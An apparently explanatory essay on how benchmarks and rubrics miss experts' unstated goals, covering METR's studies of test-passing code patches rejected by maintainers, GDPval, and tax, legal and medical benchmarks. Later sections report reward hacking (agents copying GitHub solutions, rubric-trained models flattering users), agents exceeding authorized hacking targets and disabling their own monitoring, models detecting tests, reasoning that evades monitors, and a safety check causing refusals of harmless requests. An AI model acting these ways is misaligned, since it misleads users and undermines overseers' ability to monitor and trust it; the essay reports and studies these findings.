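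Suppose the route planner has ten parcels for a new estate and estimates a 60% chance that the residents work from home during the day and a 40% chance that they work nights.

| Delivery time | Delivered if residents are home all day | Delivered if residents work nights | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Afternoon | 8 | 10 | 8.8 |

If the planner doesn't ask the driver, it should deliver in the afternoon, for an expected 8.8 successful deliveries. If it asks first, it can choose the better time in either case, which raises the expected number to 10, a gain of 1.2. Asking about the colour of the front doors would gain nothing, because no answer would change the plan.

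To train a model on this principle, Pranav M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details and gave the model a vague request. A simulated user answered the model's questions, and the researchers rewarded the model for each hidden detail it recovered. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained model helped users match a reference image more closely than the untrained one did, and it asked significantly fewer questions.

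The participants could see the image they were trying to match, whereas an expert with a tacit goal has nothing comparable to consult. The planner's calculation is similarly limited, because it can assign a value to asking about night shifts only if it already includes night shifts as a possibility.

Similar work has begun on medical questions. In one example from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a user requests a comparison of drugs, and the trained model asks about the user's purpose, then the symptom, and then who will take the drug. *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses a rubric to select training conversations in which the model's questions covered the missing information. But according to *Let Me Clarify* (2026), models still rarely ask in practice.

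### How much of the goal a rubric captures

Training a model against written criteria can improve results for real people, as the image study shows. Its findings also weaken the complaint about arbitrary weights, because all the tested systems ranked in the same order whether the hidden details were counted equally or weighted by importance. That may not hold in medicine, where one omission can matter more than everything else in the answer.

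A model in training will also find ways to earn points that the rubric's writers did not intend. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang et al., 2025) reports that models trained on rubrics began to flatter the user and praise their own answers. Adding criteria to penalize this worked for the tricks the researchers had noticed. HealthBench Professional similarly adjusts its scores for length, because a longer answer has more chances to mention something on the rubric.

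Good coverage reduces what a system can gain from such tricks. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco applied a drug-safety check to every task, their system's score fell by 13.8 points on a sample of 50, because it started refusing harmless educational requests. The rubrics detected the excess caution because they included tasks where caution was wrong. If the test had included only dangerous cases, the same change might have looked like an improvement.

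Experts also disagree with each other, and producing a single score requires resolving their disagreements. Goldfarb and colleagues had a senior expert decide, and took the deepest disagreements to a larger group, which held a majority vote if necessary. They acknowledge that this discards ambiguity that may matter. If seven doctors would send a patient to hospital and five would not, a model trained on the majority's answer learns to recommend hospital without learning that five doctors disagreed. Averaging would be no better, as the radiologists' bone-age labels showed. If the doctors disagree because a fact is missing, the model should ask for it. The patient may be the right person to ask if the disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable.

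Experts also revise their criteria as they use them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs and described *criteria drift*, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but change those criteria as they grade. Some of the criteria depended on the particular outputs the practitioners had seen. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Weiss (2026) recommends working with this drift by giving a model a loose instruction, noticing where the result feels wrong, and revising. Weiss offers no measurements, and warns that each added instruction makes the user less alert to what it leaves out.

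MYCIN's builders had already used its bad outputs to improve it. With a program called TEIRESIAS, a specialist who disagreed with MYCIN's conclusion could trace it back through the rules and add or correct one. The specialist only had to recognize the error, not foresee it. This still depends on the person looking being able to see the error. A doctor reading the haemophilia answer can see that it leaves out calling for help, but a driver reading a list of eighty stops may not notice that the boxes are in the wrong order until the van doors are open.

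## Tests of more capable models on professional work

Researchers can score an AI model's work both with an automatic check and by asking an expert whether they would accept it. When the check passes work that the expert rejects, the expert's reasons show what the check misses.

This is easiest to study in software. In an open-source project, anyone can read the code and propose a change, called a *patch*. The project's *maintainers* review each patch and decide whether to merge it into the official code. Most large projects have tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer.

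### Patches that pass their tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two kinds of check on 18 changes to two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Each change had taken the projects' own maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, asked an *agent* built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make the same changes without seeing the tests. An agent is a program that lets a model edit files and run commands over many steps.

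One request was for a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji stored as several characters. The maintainer had written 26 tests for it, using emoji, Hindi and Chinese. These tests can check whether the function returns the right text, but not whether another programmer could understand its documentation.

The agent's patches passed all the tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge.

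| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| The agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

In every row but the first, the patches that passed had about as many problems as those that failed. With only four passing patches, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that passing the tests is a poor indicator of whether a patch meets a maintainer's other requirements. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took. The agent's work was therefore useful but incomplete. Both projects are unusually strict, and a small project might have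 accepted some of these patches.

### The maintainers' own verdicts

METR's own staff had made those judgments. In METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real software problems that scores patches only by running tests. The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI.

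The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that their projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if a model's patches pass the tests on 60 of 100 problems and maintainers accept 27, the adjusted acceptance rate is 27 ÷ 68, or about 40%. The adjustment narrows the gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate from 33 points to 20.

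After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 points below the test score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. It was about as large when METR counted as accepted any patch a maintainer considered at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing a patch: it did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it ignored the project's conventions. Only quality is clearly a goal that the tests omit. The other two reasons are ordinary errors that better tests could catch. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, more patches passed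 the tests and failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of satisfying maintainers. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

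The 68% figure also shows that an expert's acceptance is not a fixed standard. METR treats the rejections of human patches as noise, though some may reflect rules that the projects adopted later. Tests taken from a past patch can also be too strict, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because their writers wanted to check that patch and not every valid solution. METR checked 27 problems and found one where the tests had rejected acceptable work.

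### A score built from maintainers' standards

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, to build a benchmark that includes maintainers' reasons for refusing a patch. Maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects and spent more than 40 hours on each. They divided their criteria into *blockers*, any one of which would stop a merge, and lesser points of quality. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero, however good its style. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, because tests that pass there can't detect the fault.

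In another task, the maintainer wanted every warning in a program to go through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, then printed the other lines directly to the same screen. The user sees the same text either way, so tests of the current output can't detect the difference. But the maintainer cared about people who would edit the code later. If one of them changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of this warning would go there.

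Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks in June 2026, 34.3%. By September the benchmark had been revised, and Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra all scored about 53% on the new version, 1.1, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The revision makes the increase hard to interpret, but the newer scores fit poorly with a forum post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, which concluded from METR's acceptance rates that models had not improved at programming for over a year. One reply attributed that result to METR's choice of models. The post also complained that nobody had measured later models as carefully, which is a fairer point, because FrontierCode's grading is automatic and relies partly on another model's judgment.

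### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Most professions have nothing like a software test, so benchmarks for them usually ask experts to compare finished work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including legal, nursing and engineering work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour.

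In the first results, from October 2025, the experts judged that the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's work 47.6% of the time. By April 2026 the figure was 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

Newer rankings mostly compare models with each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses Elo ratings, as chess does, so the difference between two ratings predicts how often each side will win. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The scale is set so that a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scores 1600. The usual Elo formula predicts that Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and about 51% with Muse Wonder Full. An earlier version of the benchmark rated human experts' work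 at about 1000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, but the scale has since changed, so current scores can't be compared with that figure.

These results are strong evidence that models can do well-described professional tasks, but weaker evidence about how they handle unstated goals. GDPval left out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge or conversation with other people, and it put the full context in each request. GDPval also tested requests cut to 42% of their original length, without details such as where to find a figure or what format the client expected. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

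Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model saves if an expert checks its work and redoes anything that isn't good enough. The average task took a person 404 minutes and the check took 109. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes, and its work beat the human's 39% of the time, so the expert had to redo the other 61%. The expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

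That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. By the same calculation, GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, would slow the expert down. If experts accepted 85% of a newer model's work and checking still took as long, the job would go about 2.3 times as fast. Even perfect work would raise that only to about 3.6 times, because the expert would still have to check it.

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Many failures were basic, such as damaged or incomplete files, so the low score was mostly due to limited ability, not hidden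 goals. Developers have since replaced the agents tested.

### Recent tests in medicine, tax and law

Physicians scored 43.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional. In September 2026, OpenAI reported scores of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.1 for the newer Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself and used one of its own models as the grader. The models now meet the written criteria better than the physicians did, but the test does not measure whether the advice helped any patient.

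A tax adviser has to get nearly everything right, because one missed form can lead to a penalty for the client. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests models on 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files of client records. The model must also find issues the client may have overlooked, and an attempt passes only if it earns at least 95% of the rubric points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing on 10.8% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed on 4.8%.

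These scores look far worse than the GDPval results, but the strict pass mark accounts for some of the difference. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria and an attempt can miss only one and still pass. A model with an 80% chance of meeting each criterion would pass about 7% of the time, and one with a 90% chance would pass about 39%. Human advisers might also fail such a rubric, just as human programmers' patches often failed to satisfy the maintainers.

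In legal work, too, a good average can hide errors. Artificial Analysis runs a version of the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a legal software company, with 120 tasks in 24 practice areas. Work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This scoring rule is much closer to how a court treats a filing than Vals AI's more forgiving rubric is.

### Reward hacking

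*Reward hacking* means meeting the literal requirements of a measured task while defeating its purpose. METR found an example in its 2025 study. The projects were public, and in several attempts the agent found the human programmer's solution on GitHub. A patch found this way can pass every test without showing whether the agent could have solved the problem itself, so METR excluded these attempts. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, agents taking the FrontierCode benchmark may use the internet, but an attempt now scores zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution.

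Looking for an existing fix would be sensible in an ordinary job. It is a hack here only because the evaluators wanted to measure problem-solving, a purpose that was not built into the tests. Reward hacking can therefore be another result of an incomplete objective, and an observer who doesn't know the purpose may be unable to tell the hack from good work.

In other cases the agent breaks a limit its user has set. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks with an authorized target, to see whether they would attack something else. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described agents taking routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

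### Do the older failures carry over?

The older cases involved narrow systems that predicted a cost, a diagnosis or a resemblance to past employees. The argument that more capable systems will have the same trouble has three premises:

1. Training still rewards something that developers can measure.
2. Part of what experts want remains unstated, so the measure leaves it out.
3. The more strongly a system optimizes an incomplete measure, the further its results depart from what experts want.

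**Measurable rewards.** Developers often train models on tasks that can be checked automatically. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the kinds that pass the check more likely. If the check consists of software tests, training doesn't reward clear documentation. METR suggests that this may be why models do better on work that a program can grade.

But the reward can be broader, because a second model can grade documentation, tone or style against a rubric. METR accepts that the gap may close if such grading works well enough. In GDPval, an automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Models also learn many professional norms from human writing, without needing a separate reward for them. The premise is true, but a modern model's training covers much more of an expert's goal than a single label such as the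 cost of care. A grading model still makes mistakes, and models can learn to exploit them during training, as when models trained on rubrics began to flatter their users.

The best objection to the premise that unstated goals cause these failures is that a capable model can infer many of those goals and ask about the rest. For example, a planner built on a language model would not need a driver to explain that vans cannot park in front of a fire station. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling routine gaps from context and asking questions when the answer could change the outcome. It gives examples, but does not report how often the model asks the right question or fails to ask one.

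*A model can know a norm and still not act on it.* More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. The model could view its own pages as images, but did so in only 15% of cases. When Patwardhan and colleagues added an instruction to check every page, it did so in 97% of cases and the squares disappeared. The share of slide files with serious formatting errors also fell, but only from 86% to 64%. The experts preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often with the added instruction.

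The model could meet an obvious professional standard but mostly did not. However, a written instruction removed one fault completely without new training data, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues had to train new models to correct the health score. The instruction worked because somebody had seen the squares and knew what to ask for. When experts notice a fault only months later, as with code that is hard to change, they have much less information for writing such an instruction.

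The software benchmarks don't show whether models lack knowledge of maintainers' norms or know them but fail to apply them. Researchers could test this by showing Claude Opus 4.8 both versions of the long warning and asking which one a maintainer would prefer. If it chose the right one but kept writing the other, it would know the norm but not apply it, and reminders might help. For FrontierCode, OpenAI reminded GPT-6 Astra that "the goal is clean, mergeable code", but did not publish a score without the reminder.

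The premise about stronger optimization has the least support from tests of real models. The theorem on omitted values is about objectives pushed to their limit, which actual models may never reach. METR found that maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The difference was much smaller, and statistically indistinguishable from zero, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than test scores.

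The work can improve even as the gap widens. If a model's test score rises from 40% to 70% while acceptance rises from 20% to 40%, the gap grows from 20 points to 30, but maintainers accept twice as many patches. The theorem's warning would apply if acceptance fell as the test score rose. METR estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need, and these estimates contain one hint of this pattern.

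| Model | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the tests, but the maintainers rated its work lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on both measures, however, and METR warns that these estimates are unstable because few of the tasks were very short or very long. Differences between OpenAI's and Anthropic's training methods could also explain the pattern.

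Evidence from people at work is more encouraging. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took longer when they used AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) finds that newer models appear to speed programmers up. METR considers the experiment's method unreliable by then, because some programmers declined to take part or held back some of their work, and thinks the true gain was probably larger than the data showed. The tools have become more useful to these experts despite any remaining gap between tests and acceptance.

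### What is different about capable systems

A driver who knows the streets can easily judge a route planner's output, but experts may be unable to check the work of more capable models. The human patches in METR's follow-up changed about 17 lines on average, while some GDPval tasks would take a professional several weeks. Patwardhan and colleagues asked new experts to re-evaluate GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. The experts preferred the model's version in about 23% of their ratings and described its work as bad or catastrophic in about 29%.

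Experts short of time may also rely on what they can see quickly. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in GDPval partly because of its layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was more accurate. Good presentation is part of professional work, but when experts cannot check the substance, their approval is also a proxy, and a system trained on it could learn to produce work that looks right to them.

Language models can also sometimes recognize a test. A sepsis model gives the same score for the same patient record whether or not anyone is auditing it, but a language model responds to everything in its input, including signs that the situation is artificial. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes cases in which the model wrote that it suspected a test. If a model's behaviour depends on such signs, good test results may not carry over to ordinary use. Reading the model's written reasoning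 can help detect this, but OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's when it was told to evade monitoring in tests. This makes Astra's perfect record on the authorized-target test somewhat less reassuring.

Agents can also act before anyone can override them. A driver can ignore a bad route, but if an agent plans the route at five in the morning and texts eighty customers a delivery time, the depot will have promised those times before the driver arrives. MultiCo's hiring software similarly rejected applicants whom managers never met. An agent with access to email, bookings and payments can act this early in many more kinds of work.

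Experts' overrides, such as those of Virginia's judges or Alibaba's packers, are a source of information about their goals. That source is also lost if nobody reviews the agent's choices before they take effect.

A partial remedy is for the agent to stop and ask before doing anything important. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra continues with sensible assumptions if the user does not reply, but waits for an answer on consequential decisions. Someone still has to determine which decisions are consequential in a particular workplace. For example, people who have never had to explain a missed delivery to a customer may not realize that texting a delivery time is consequential.
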